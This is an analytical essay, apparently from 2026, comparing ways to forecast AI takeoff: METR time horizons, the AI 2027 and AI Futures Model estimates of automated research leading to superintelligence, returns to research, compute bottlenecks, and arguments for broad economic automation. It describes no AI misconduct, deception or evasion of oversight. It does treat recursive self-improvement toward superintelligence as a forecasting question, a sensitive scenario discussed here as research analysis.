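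**Easy checking** is the explanation with the best evidence. Greenblatt argues that it helps in two ways. During training, a company can automatically reward the model for each correct result. Later, while working on a project, the model can write its own tests and fix what fails, so a bad early decision seldom ruins the result. Greenblatt thinks the model's ability to check its own work matters more. When only the company can check a task, during training, AI performance seems to be much closer to its performance on tasks that are hard for anyone to check than on tasks the model can check itself. The trials described above support this, although they also show that easy checking helps little when the problem needs a new idea.

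**Available data** matters because models learn from examples, and some kinds of work leave few of them. The internet is full of code and solved problems but holds few complete records of how a manager handled a difficult year. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that an AI agent that books travel has to learn from unusual cases, which it will often meet only through real work in real organisations. Adding more chips does not shorten the time needed to gain that experience.

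**The consequences of errors** can delay the use of AI by years, even where its ability grows quickly. Narayanan gives this as the reason AI tools that write research reports were more useful than agents that shop online. It is easier for a reader to ignore a bad paragraph than for a customer to return a bad purchase.

METR's curves indicate the rough size of this effect. With the slope that METR treats as typical, halving a task's length multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8. A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which its odds of success are even. Raising those odds to 99 to 1, or 99% success, takes about 7.7 halvings of the task's length or, if the length is fixed, about 7.7 doublings of the model's horizon.

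| Reliability needed | Doublings after reaching 50% | Delay if a doubling takes four months |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.7 | 15 months |
| 99% | 7.7 | 31 months |
| 99.9% | 11.5 | 46 months |

AI could therefore become able to do two jobs of equal length and difficulty nearly four years apart because only one of them tolerates failure. The calculation assumes that the curve keeps its shape at very high success rates, which few tests can confirm. The delay is also shorter when work is easy to check, since a model that catches its own mistakes doesn't need to get as much right on the first attempt.

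**Context and learning on the job** separate a new employee from one who has been there for years. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that an eight-hour time horizon corresponds to what a new hire or an outside contractor could do in eight hours. An experienced employee, who knows the customers and remembers what failed last year, may need only an hour for the same job. An eight-hour horizon may therefore cover only an hour of that employee's work, so AI would need a much longer horizon to replace them.

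Models were poor at learning from experience until very recently. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* tested them on a board game played ten times. Fable 5.2 and two versions of Gemini 4 were the first models to improve substantially with practice, and they gained almost as much as people did. This is real progress on a weakness that many sceptics thought fundamental. However, employees have to learn in workplaces that lack the fixed rules and clear result of a board game.

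**Physical action** combines several of these difficulties. A robot can't practise a million times overnight outside a simulation, and its mistakes break things. Tesla's doubling time of 20 months, against about four for software, fits this explanation, but it comes from one company's product and a task where errors can kill. METR's data can't show how much of the slower progress is due to the physical world and how much to the need for reliability. Progress may be speeding up, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions substantial progress on robotics evaluations.

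**Companies' training choices** are the cause they could change most quickly. Epoch AI calculates separate versions of its capabilities index for mathematics and software engineering. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. If differences between the subjects were the only cause, the same model would usually lead in both. The three-point difference is small, but it fits the older pattern in which Claude models did better at agentic coding than at mathematics.

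Computer use may be another example. OSWorld found that 75% of the failures it examined came from inaccurate mouse clicks, a narrow fault that a company could fix once it decided to work on it.

Judgement looks harder to fix this way. Greenblatt thinks that a model's taste comes either from pretraining or from reinforcement learning in the same domain, and that it transfers poorly between domains. Where companies do little reinforcement learning, taste would then improve only as fast as pretraining, which Greenblatt estimated to be two to three times slower than overall AI progress. Greenblatt added that unusually fast pretraining progress in 2026 might remove the problem. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since February, but the models that Epoch AI tested in October still failed mostly on judgement.

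### Erdil's case against extrapolating from today's strengths

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that past forecasters were usually wrong when they assumed that AI's strengths and weaknesses at the time would persist.

In 2013 the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne expected computers to take over tasks for which a programmer could write rules for every contingency. Deep learning then produced systems whose workings no programmer had specified. Later in the decade, when most AI systems classified images or predicted sales, economists began to describe AI as a technology that lowers the cost of prediction. Soon afterwards, language models were writing essays. Erdil also reproduces a 2016 *Harvard Business Review* table of what AI could do, which includes none of the abilities that seemed important by 2025, such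 as programming, mathematics and answering questions about a text.

Erdil accepts extrapolation for tasks that AI can already do to some minimal standard, but for other tasks would start from their intrinsic difficulty, judged by how much computing power the brain uses for them, how much data exists, and how many resources it takes to check whether an attempt succeeded. Animals have been evolving the ability to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, while people have had very little time to evolve an ability for science. Erdil therefore expects AI to match people at scientific reasoning before it matches them at physical skills, even though people find science much harder.

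The same method also gives a date, but with much less certainty. Erdil supposes that discovering algorithms as good as the brain's takes between what developers have already used, up to 10³⁰ operations, and 10⁴⁵, a physical upper limit on what evolution could have used. If every power of ten in that range is equally likely, a thousandfold increase in computing power by 2030 covers 3 of the 15 powers and gives a 20% chance of finding such algorithms by then. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, then adds that the true figure should be higher because developers can make up for worse algorithms with more computing power. The estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption that every power of ten is equally likely, which there is little reason to believe.

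Erdil's historical argument is much stronger than this calculation, but it applies mainly to periods when the field changed its methods. Developers have kept broadly the same methods since Erdil wrote in March 2025, and AI's strengths and weaknesses have changed less than in those periods. Models were already strong where answers were easy to check, and they are now far stronger there. Frey and Osborne thought computers would do best where success is easy to measure. They were partly right, but because of reinforcement learning, which is not the reason they expected.

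AI was poor at computer use in 2025, but that had changed within 18 months. METR's estimate of the growth rate correctly suggested improvement, while a forecast based on AI's ability at the time would have missed it. Present rates of progress seem to be a better guide than present levels of ability, at least for a year or two and for tasks that AI can already do a little.

### How long the lags could last

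Greenblatt expects AI to exceed humans at everything between three months and four years after AI research is fully automated. Greenblatt thinks current models make up for weak general reasoning with enormous knowledge and well-practised methods, so they might automate AI research while still learning less efficiently than people. A large workforce of automated researchers would then probably work out how to close the remaining gaps. Greenblatt thinks that by the time AI learns as well as a person, it will be far better than people at most things.

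The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) during 2027 and gives top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) about an even chance of arriving before 2028. These forecasts imply a typical gap of months, near the short end of Greenblatt's range, though the two intervals are defined slightly differently because TED-AI covers only cognitive tasks.

Greenblatt's longest lag is 16 times the shortest, and much of that uncertainty is about what determines how fast the weaker domains improve. Suppose a domain is 50 times behind when research becomes fully automated. If automated researchers can cut its doubling time from four months to two weeks, it catches up in under three months. But if the doubling time depends on trials in hospitals or on roads, it stays at four months and the lag is almost two years. With self-driving's doubling time of 20 months, the lag would be over nine years.

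Narayanan expects AI abilities in much of the economy to advance only as fast as real-world experience allows, and therefore expects some domains to keep lagging. Even a company with a million automated researchers would have to wait for hospitals and law firms to try its systems, find the faults and report them. Narayanan also observes that people redefine their jobs around whatever AI can't yet do. An AI that could do everything an accountant did in 2026 might therefore be unable to do an accountant's job in 2030.

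Cotra answers that AI might learn general skills from games, code and simulations, and then need very little experience of each new job. An AI company could develop such a system almost entirely through simulations and internal use, and outsiders would see few signs of it until the company used it for other work. Narayanan agreed that strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks would be strong evidence against a speed limit.

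Recent results on games partly meet that test. Astra won 35% of its games at the hardest setting of Slay the Spire 2, which came out only this year, so it can't have relied on years of published advice about that game. It could still draw on what it knew of the original, and top human players win about 95%. Success at a second game is also weak evidence that a model would succeed in an unfamiliar office. Mollick (2026) found in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that even the strongest public model still falls well behind people in parts of many computer-based tasks, although its remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors and have become harder to describe.

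## The argument for forecasting takeoff from research ability

If AI becomes good at AI research well before it becomes good at nursing or management, forecasters could extrapolate its research ability and treat the rest of takeoff as a consequence of it. The argument for doing this has four premises.

1. The speed of takeoff depends mainly on how fast AI software improves.
2. The speed of software improvement depends mainly on the supply of AI research labour.
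3. AI can take over this labour before it can do most other work.
4. AI that excels at research can then close its gaps in other domains.

If only the first three hold, AI research could speed up enormously while AI doctors and lawyers stay below human level for years. Takeoff ends with AI far beyond humans at nearly everything, so it also requires the fourth.

### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

The best-known forecast of this kind accompanies AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, a company automates coding in March 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of the year. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain that pace in *Takeoff Forecast*. They take the March date as given and assume that training compute stops growing, so all further progress comes from software.

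The forecast has four milestones. A superhuman coder matches the company's best programmer but works 30 times as fast, and the company can run 30 copies for each of its human researchers. This standard is higher than the one for an automated coder. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) meets the same standard for all of AI research. A superintelligent AI researcher has a lead over the best human researcher that is twice the best researcher's lead over the median. Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over human professionals at every cognitive task.

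For each gap between milestones, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long human researchers would take to cross it without help from AI. They then estimate how many times faster software improves with AI at each milestone. They think humans would need four years to get from a superhuman coder to a SAR, and that a superhuman coder makes progress 5 times as fast. At that speed the step would take 0.8 years. But AI keeps improving along the way, and by the end of the step it makes progress 25 times as fast. If the speed-up grows exponentially from *a* to *b* as the work proceeds, and the human-only time is *H*, then

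time = (*H* / *a*) × (1 − *a*/*b*) / ln(*b*/*a*).

For this step the formula gives (4/5) × 0.8 / 1.61, or 0.40 years, which is just under five months.

| Step | Human-only time | Speed-up at start and end | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to SAR | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months |
| SAR to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months |

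On these figures, AI would do 118 years of human research in about ten months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own simulation gives nearly the same times. Its median for the first step is slightly shorter because it includes a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a SAR.

Most of the inputs are guesses. The 19 years, for example, come from a rough calculation about diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that AI matches a median researcher after the equivalent of 10 years of human research and the best researcher after 5 more, so total research grows by a factor of 1.5 between the two. The next milestone is twice as large a step, so total research has to grow by 1.5², from 15 years to about 34, which is 19 more.

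The speed-ups rely heavily on small surveys. For the SAR, two survey-based methods gave speed-ups of 24 and 26, while multiplying guesses about separate causes gave 417. Kokotajlo and Lifland felt 417 was too high and chose 25. They admit the forecast depends substantially on intuition, and their 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. Halving every speed-up would lengthen the ten months to about 21.

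### The AI Futures Model

At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced this calculation with the AI Futures Model, which simulates the feedback loop directly and accounts for growth in computing power. Lifland explains the model in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview released in August 2026.

The model has three stages. The first extrapolates METR's time horizon to predict when an automated coder will arrive, adjusting for slower growth in compute and for AI's contribution to research. The second estimates how quickly AI with automated coding acquires the research taste of the best human researcher and so becomes a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). The last stage runs from the SAR to superintelligence, and its length depends on how strongly better AI research produces still better researchers.

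Research taste matters more than coding in the last stage because chips are limited. Lifland recalls that in the model, even infinite coding labour would make research only about 15 times as fast, since the company would soon have more code than it could test. A researcher with five times the taste, as the model defines it, gets five times as much research out of the same chips.

Two quantities determine whether better taste alone accelerates progress. Each tenfold gain in software efficiency multiplies research effort by 10^*M*, and the next tenfold gain requires total research to grow by a factor of 10^*β*. Progress accelerates if *M* is greater than *β*. Suppose *M* is 1. If *β* is 0.8, AI does ten times as much research per month after each gain but needs only 6.3 times as much for the next one, which therefore takes 37% less time. If *β* is 1.2, the next gain needs 15.8 times as much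 research and takes 58% longer.

With Lifland's central settings at the model's launch, taste alone did not produce an explosion. Each doubling of AI's speed-up took 20% longer than the one before, whereas in the AI 2027 forecast each took about 30% less time. Doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations, and in the others AI could still reach superintelligence with more compute. In the interview, given before the group's November revisions, Lifland's median time from automated coder to superintelligence was two years, with roughly a one-in-five chance of more than ten.

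The project estimates *M* from a survey of how much research taste varies among company researchers and from how quickly AI has passed through the human range at other tasks. Lifland says essentially nobody has publicly studied how fast AI's research taste improves as models become more capable. A forecast meant to extrapolate research ability therefore has to use a growth rate from other domains for its most important parameter.

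### Software and training compute

Software is the natural focus for a forecast of fast takeoff because, as GovAI points out, better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of recent AI progress to growth in training compute, but compute could not suddenly start growing 25 times as fast.

The distinction between software and compute is less clear than this suggests. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes experiments that compared the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a tiny training run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. Extrapolating to a very large run gives a factor of over 20,000.

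Even if nobody had invented anything after the Transformer, yearly measurements of efficiency would have shown rapid software progress as training runs grew. That progress would stop if training compute stopped growing. The evidence is shaky because the experiments covered only small runs and the extrapolation spans about five orders of magnitude. Better training data also explains much of the measured progress, and gains from data may depend less on scale.

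The 2026 evidence from Anthropic favours the software premise. METR found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, even though its training compute was growing no faster. But compute was still growing, so the finding can't show how fast software would improve without that growth.

### Returns to research and the compute bottleneck

The premise about research labour depends on the returns to research, *r*, because extra labour produces self-sustaining acceleration only if *r* is above 1. In Forethought's 2025 report on the software intelligence explosion, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use historical estimates whose ranges mostly include 1. Davidson's best guess for *r* fell from 2 in 2022 to 1.2 by 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures imply about 4. They give more weight to the new abilities that better software makes possible, while Davidson mainly measures how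 much less compute it takes to match old ones.

Eth and Davidson argue that some of the historical estimates are too low because they are based on software becoming only three times as efficient each year. Epoch AI suggests about ten times, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Using tenfold growth instead would roughly double *r*, because it is 3.3 doublings a year and threefold growth is 1.6.

The main objection is that researchers also need chips for experiments. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used the number of published papers to measure research effort in three fields of AI. GovAI reports that their central estimates of *r*, the returns to research effort, ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, and calculates that returns this high would make progress ten times as fast within about 18 months of full automation. But these estimates come from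 a period when researchers' supply of chips was also growing, whereas in a software intelligence explosion only labour would grow.

Ho and Whitfill also made an estimate that includes compute as a research input. OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. If compute supplies two thirds of research input and labour one third, and software efficiency triples each year, *r* is just under 1. With compute fixed, only labour's one-third share counts, which lowers *r* to about 0.3. The same correction lowers the paper-based estimates to between 0.4 and 0.6.

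The next table repeats the OpenAI calculation with Epoch AI's faster rate of software progress and with the labour share of 0.55 from Greenblatt's formula.

| *r* with chips fixed | Software efficiency triples each year | Software efficiency grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share of one third | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Labour share of 0.55 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Acceleration sustains itself in only one of the four cases, but the inputs for that case are at least as plausible as those for the other three. We therefore can't determine from the historical data whether acceleration would sustain itself.

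The calculation also assumes that a company can partly make up for scarce chips with more labour. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tests this with data on AI companies' compute and wages. In its baseline model, labour substitutes well for compute. In an alternative model, where researchers need ever larger experiments to keep up with frontier models, extra labour is almost useless without extra chips. Developers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, according to GovAI, but some ideas that work at small scale fail at large scale.

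Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that they have allowed for scarce chips. Based on informal polls, they guess that researchers would work at 40% of their present speed with a tenth of their present compute, and at 22% with a thirtieth. Researchers who think 30 times as fast with the same chips have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of thought, so by these estimates they would make progress about 7 times as fast (30 × 0.22). One of the polls had only six respondents, all AI safety researchers, and Kokotajlo and Lifland used their own judgement to lower the estimate it gave. The calculation illustrates how research could still speed up considerably with scarce chips, but it is poor evidence that this would happen.

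Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how close AI companies are to self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, companies reach this threshold once each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of their own speed-up suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over 14 points, about a year's progress at the recent rate, a 15% gain per point would multiply productivity by seven, and a 9% gain would multiply it by 3.3. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, so companies could cross the threshold soon.

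Events at Anthropic in 2026 strengthen the weaker claim that AI labour speeds up software progress. Cotra estimates that algorithms there improve two to three times as fast as before, which is compatible with AI 2027's forecast of a fivefold speed-up from a superhuman coder. But if Tadepalli is right that more chips for experiments caused much of the acceleration, labour caused less of it. The stronger claim, that labour alone can sustain acceleration, remains untested because no company has multiplied its research labour while holding its chips fixed.

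### The Amdahl criticism of AI 2027

Critics have called AI 2027 a bet against Amdahl's law, which limits the overall speed-up when part of the work stays slow. Under that law, AI can make research 250 times as fast only if the tasks it can't speed up take less than 0.4% of researchers' time, or about one working day a year. For a 2,000-fold speed-up, the limit is one hour a year.

Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for slow tasks in their estimate for the superhuman coder. They expect it to make coding about 100 times as fast but research only 5 times as fast, because experiments take time to run and people still have to interpret them. Much of the fivefold gain would come from using chips better, since faster coding would let a company give all its experiment chips to its most urgent project without leaving them idle, find bugs before an experiment starts, and stop failing runs early.

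For later milestones, they reply that better research decisions can make up for slow tasks. Suppose implementing experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up at all. Research could still become more than twice as fast if AI chose much better experiments, because the company would need fewer of them. After learning how much of the work a SAR was supposed to cover, one critic accepted that the objection had mostly come from misunderstanding the milestones.

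The slow part may also shrink as AI improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that can't easily replace one another, some of which only humans can do. More capable AI reduces the human-only share. If that share starts at 20% and halves with each doubling of AI technology, the maximum speedup under Amdahl's law rises from 5x to 10x and then to 20x. But the model leaves out chips for experiments, and nobody has measured how fast the human-only share is shrinking.

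These replies rebut the simplest version of the criticism, but they require AI's taste to improve far beyond the human range. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that AI could eventually choose experiments at least 1,000 times as well as the best people. Their main evidence is a survey of eight current and former researchers at leading companies. The median estimate was that replacing typical researchers with the best ones would make progress 3.25 times as fast through better taste. AI may be able to far surpass the best researchers, but a difference of this size among humans is weak evidence that AI could surpass them by a factor of 1,000.

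Waiting for training runs is a harder problem. According to GovAI, training runs can take three months or more, while AI 2027's last two steps take 3.6 and 1.9 months. A company could keep improving one model after its main training run, or find ways to train faster, but nobody knows how much either method can help.

### Why research might come first

AI companies have several advantages in automating their own work. GovAI points out that AI research is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, and that companies have more data on their own workflows than on anyone else's. An agent doing AI research can change a training method, run it and see whether the model improves, while an agent working in biology may have to wait for cells to grow.

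AI companies also face few barriers to using what they build. A hospital that wants to adopt a new model has to consider regulators, patient records and the harm a mistake could do. An AI company can give the model to its own researchers before releasing it to anyone else, and its engineers can fix whatever goes wrong. It also has a strong motive to use the model this way, because faster research would put it ahead of its competitors.

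Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett object that research requires such a broad set of abilities that AI might automate most ordinary work first. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that research requires broad abilities but expect incentives and data to matter more, and cite the early automation of coding.

The evidence from 2026 supports this premise more than any other. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, and OpenAI reports that staff use AI in nearly every part of the company. GovAI mentions tentative extrapolations that AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

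But the evidence is strongest for coding, and full automation also requires taste. Agents showed poor judgement in the 2026 tests by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues. GPT-6 also fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers complete in hours or days.

The premise is also about how research compares with other work, but most of the figures cover only research. Companies have counted how much of their own research AI leads, but a proper test would need similar counts from law firms, banks and hospitals. Mathematics is already an exception to the expected order, since AI proved famous theorems in 2026 while it still struggled to invent a training method.

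### From research to everything else

AI 2027 spends little more than a sentence arguing that research ability leads to general ability. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that once AI is extremely good at AI research, "lots of these skills will transfer to other domains". They treat the step from a superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence at every cognitive task as half as large as the step from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to a superintelligent one.

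Under that assumption, the remaining domains add little time to the forecast. Covering half the distance requires total research to grow by a factor of 1.5, so after 34 years' worth of research, another 17 years' worth is needed. AI that works 250 times as fast as humans would finish that in under four weeks. In that time, it would have to overtake the best people in law, medicine, diplomacy and every other kind of mental work.

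One reader objected that this step was badly under-argued given its importance to the conclusion. A member of the AI 2027 team agreed that they had not justified it thoroughly, said they hadn't got around to it, and gave two reasons to expect transfer. An AI that can carry out long research projects in many different situations must be able to plan, notice mistakes and change course, and those skills are useful in most jobs. An AI that learns from less data than people do could also pick up the specialist knowledge of a new field very quickly.

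The second reason assumes that automated researchers will first solve learning from little data. They might, and recent models improve with practice at a board game, which suggests that the problem is tractable. The first reason is harder to reconcile with Greenblatt's belief that taste transfers poorly between domains in current models. Good judgement about training runs may be little help in judging whether a witness is lying.

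Some defenders of AI 2027 argue instead that a SAR would already have to compete with the best human experts at nearly everything except vision. Research involves writing, statistics, management and planning, so an AI that was poor at any of them could not replace a whole research staff. That would leave very little transfer to explain. But this argument weakens the premise that AI can automate research before most other work. It also implies that forecasters should pay attention to nearly every skill, since AI would need nearly all of them to automate research.

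Conversely, an AI could automate research with only a narrow set of skills. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from the broad ones that most economic effects depend on. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones, so it could speed up with little benefit to organisations such as hospitals. AI might even be too narrow to sustain the loop if it could optimise existing algorithms but not invent the new kinds needed for further progress.

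Automated researchers could still close the gaps by working on them directly. They would not need to be good at medicine to design training that produces a good medical AI, just as human researchers have built models that can answer more legal questions than they can. This is the strongest argument for the premise because it doesn't rely on skills transferring by themselves. Its weak point is that the training needs real-world data and feedback, which extra researchers may not be able to speed up.

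Nothing in 2026 tests this premise directly, because no AI yet does all of a company's research. A developer could test part of it now by giving one copy of a model heavy extra training in AI research, then checking whether that copy also outperforms the original at legal or medical work.

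## The argument for forecasting takeoff from broad capability

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think most of AI's gaps in law and medicine will have closed by the time AI research is automated, leaving few for automated researchers to close. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they predict that AI will take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully replace researchers. They therefore think ordinary abilities, such as browsing the web and using commercial software, matter more to track than performance on research tasks.

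Proponents of forecasting takeoff from broad capability argue that research adds less to economic growth than people assume, and that automating AI research alone would soon lead to a shortage of experiments. They also argue that a researcher's job requires very broad abilities, so an AI that could do all of it could already do most other jobs.

### How much growth comes from research

US output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Roughly half of that growth came from capital deepening, or giving each worker more machines and buildings. Another 0.8 percentage points came from total factor productivity, the growth left over after accounting for extra labour and capital. According to Erdil and Barnett, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes 0.2 points of this to R&D funded by private firms. They add about 0.2 points for public research. R&D then explains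 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or about a fifth. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of known techniques explain much of the rest.

This calculation understates the contribution of research, because firms buy many of their new machines in response to new technology. In the standard growth model, if labour accounts for 60% of output, each point of productivity growth eventually leads to about 1.7 points of growth in output per hour (1/0.6). Including the extra investment raises the share due to R&D from 21% to 35%, which is still a minority.

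Past growth may also be a poor guide because people limited the amount of research. One reader pointed out that a scientist takes 28 years to grow up and train, and can do only a few hours of hard thinking a day. Erdil and Barnett partly answer this by comparing elasticities, which give the percentage rise in output from 1% more of an input. Labour's elasticity is about 0.6, and they estimate that R&D's is about a fifth of that. Ten times the labour would multiply output by 4, and ten times the R&D would multiply it by 1.3. Even if R&D drove all productivity growth, its elasticity would be about 0.3, and ten times the R&D would only double output.

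But multiplying research labour by ten takes far fewer AI workers than multiplying all labour by ten, because the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research. If research has a fifth of the effect for a twentieth of the cost, the first AI workers would add roughly four times as much to output in research as in an average job. One critic reached a similar conclusion from salaries, arguing that if the first AI workers were expensive to run, companies would use them where people earn the most, and AI researchers earn a great deal. Ordinary work would still account for most of the total value once AI workers were plentiful, because research also has diminishing returns.

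### Economic value and takeoff speed

Several readers objected that a cure for cancer is worth far more than its effect on economic output. Barnett answered that technological progress also depends on infrastructure, tools and the people who put inventions to use, so a low value for R&D doesn't mean a low value for technology. Barnett's more precise claim was that automating R&D alone would raise output by much less than automating other labour.

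This claim is about economic value, and it could be true whether takeoff is fast or slow. Suppose an AI company automates its own research and so takes two years instead of ten to develop AI that can do all desk work. Other firms then use that AI for accounting, sales and law. Nearly all the economic value comes from ordinary work, but automating research brought it forward by eight years. Conversely, AI could discover valuable medicines while AI itself improved slowly.

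A forecaster can therefore accept the growth accounting and still base a takeoff forecast on research ability. The only reasons to expect a different kind of takeoff are the shortage of experiments and the breadth of a researcher's job.

### An elasticity borrowed from manufacturing

Erdil and Barnett think that if researchers' effort were the only input, the odds would be about even that software progress could sustain its own acceleration. If chips for experiments are a second input, the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. They know of no good estimate for AI research, so they borrow a figure of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. At that value, firms increase the ratio of machines to workers by 0.7% when wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines.

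If the elasticity *σ* is below 1, the scarce input limits how fast research can go. In the standard formula, with equal weight on labour and chips, unlimited labour with a fixed number of chips can make research at most 2^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)) times as fast.

| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed-up from unlimited labour |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 512 |
| 1 | No limit |

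At 0.7, AI labour would soon reach its maximum effect, and progress would slow as discoveries got harder. This fits Erdil and Barnett's conclusion that the acceleration would end before software became ten times as efficient. At 0.9, the limit would hardly matter. We can't tell from factory data which row describes AI research. Erdil and Barnett admit that their evidence is poor, though they still treat self-sustaining software progress as unlikely by default.

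They also point out that programmers had automated much of their own work by 2025 without an explosion of progress. That evidence is much weaker now, because METR estimates that AI has since sped up progress at Anthropic.

One critic noted that the article leaves out another feedback loop, in which AI designs better chips. AI could also help manufacture more of them, and Forethought gives about an 80% chance that this alone would sustain accelerating progress. But making many more chips requires factories, equipment and suppliers, so a takeoff that depended on chip production would look a lot like the broad automation that Erdil and Barnett expect.

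### How broad a researcher's job is

A model would need more than good reasoning to do much of the work of researchers, according to Erdil and Barnett. They examined the 14 tasks that the occupational database O\*NET lists for medical scientists and judged that six, including writing papers and applying for grants, require only abstract reasoning. They put only one of the five most important tasks in this group. The other four include handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies of disease. They also had the language model GPT-4.5 label the tasks of 12 research occupations, and found that much of the work involves physical tasks or acting independently over a long period.

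Some of the labels are debatable. Erdil and Barnett classed teaching doctors as abstract reasoning but did not class planning a study that way. Their count also gives every task the same weight, however many hours it takes.

More importantly, AI researchers run their experiments by writing code, and don't have to prepare tissue or operate an electron microscope. AI could therefore replace an AI researcher while still being unable to stack shelves, although retail work is one of the common jobs that Erdil and Barnett contrast with science.

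Other parts of their argument do apply to AI research. They say a complete replacement for a researcher has to operate software through a screen, coordinate with colleagues and keep a complicated project on course for a long time. Many other desk jobs require the same abilities. Forecasters therefore have some reason to expect AI research and much other desk work to become automatable at around the same time, but little reason to expect nursing or retail work to become automatable first.

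O\*NET is too coarse to show how broad AI research is. For its closest occupation, computer and information research scientist, the first task is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI found such descriptions too vague, so it wrote its own list of AI research tasks and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI needs little or no human help. A fair test of Erdil and Barnett's claim would compare these ratings with equally detailed ones for accountants, lawyers and office managers.

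How early AI can take over a job depends on more than breadth. One critic argued that in research the best ideas matter most and many bad ones can be tolerated, whereas surgeons have to get it right every time. If so, an AI that was only occasionally brilliant could be useful in research before it was reliable enough for surgery. Another reader replied that researchers do things nobody has done before, so AI has fewer examples to learn from. Bad ideas are also a bigger problem when testing each one takes scarce chips.

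Erdil and Barnett's argument is also about replacing researchers completely. AI can speed up research much earlier if people keep doing the tasks it does badly, as they do at Anthropic. A forecast of when AI will replace the last human researcher may therefore miss much of the acceleration.

Even if research requires many abilities, a general score may not predict when AI will have them all. A company needs people until AI is good enough at the last necessary skill, and an average can keep rising while that skill hardly improves. The breadth of the job is a reason to track many skills separately, which isn't possible with a single number such as the ECI.

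### Davidson's compute-centric model

Erdil and Barnett expect the growing number of AI workers across the economy to be the main force behind takeoff. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines whether this could make the economy grow about ten times as fast. Although a country can't buy more people with its extra output, it can build more chips and run more AI workers on them. Those workers produce more output, which pays for more chips. If the larger economy is also more productive, doubling labour and capital more than doubles output, and growth accelerates.

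Davidson's model for Open Philanthropy combines this economic loop with the automation of AI research. It starts from a general measure, the effective compute in the largest training run. Davidson guessed that a run of 10³² operations with 2020 software would produce an AI able to perform 20% of cognitive tasks, and that 10³⁶ operations would be enough for all of them.

The model tracks research tasks separately and assumes that automating them takes slightly less effective compute than automating cognitive tasks across the economy. Suppose, for illustration, that research tasks need a tenth as much, and that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds 20 percentage points to the share of tasks AI can do. When AI can do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, it can do 40% of research tasks.

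If AI automates a share *x* of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies research output by at least 1/(1 − *x*). Running many more AIs on the automated tasks raises this multiplier further, up to 1/(1 − *x*)³ under Davidson's best guess about bottlenecks.

| Research tasks automated | Minimum speed-up | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.95 |
| 40% | 1.7 | 4.6 |
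| 75% | 4 | 64 |

A head start in research therefore makes the general takeoff faster, and it makes the length of takeoff depend on which tasks the forecaster counts. In Davidson's simulations, the median time for AI to go from 20% to 100% was 2.9 years for tasks across the economy and 4.3 years for research tasks. The research interval is longer because it starts earlier, when AI has automated little research and progress is still slow.

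The model has a separate output for research automation, but it calculates research ability from effective compute. A company could change the relationship between compute and research ability by training an AI system specifically for research.

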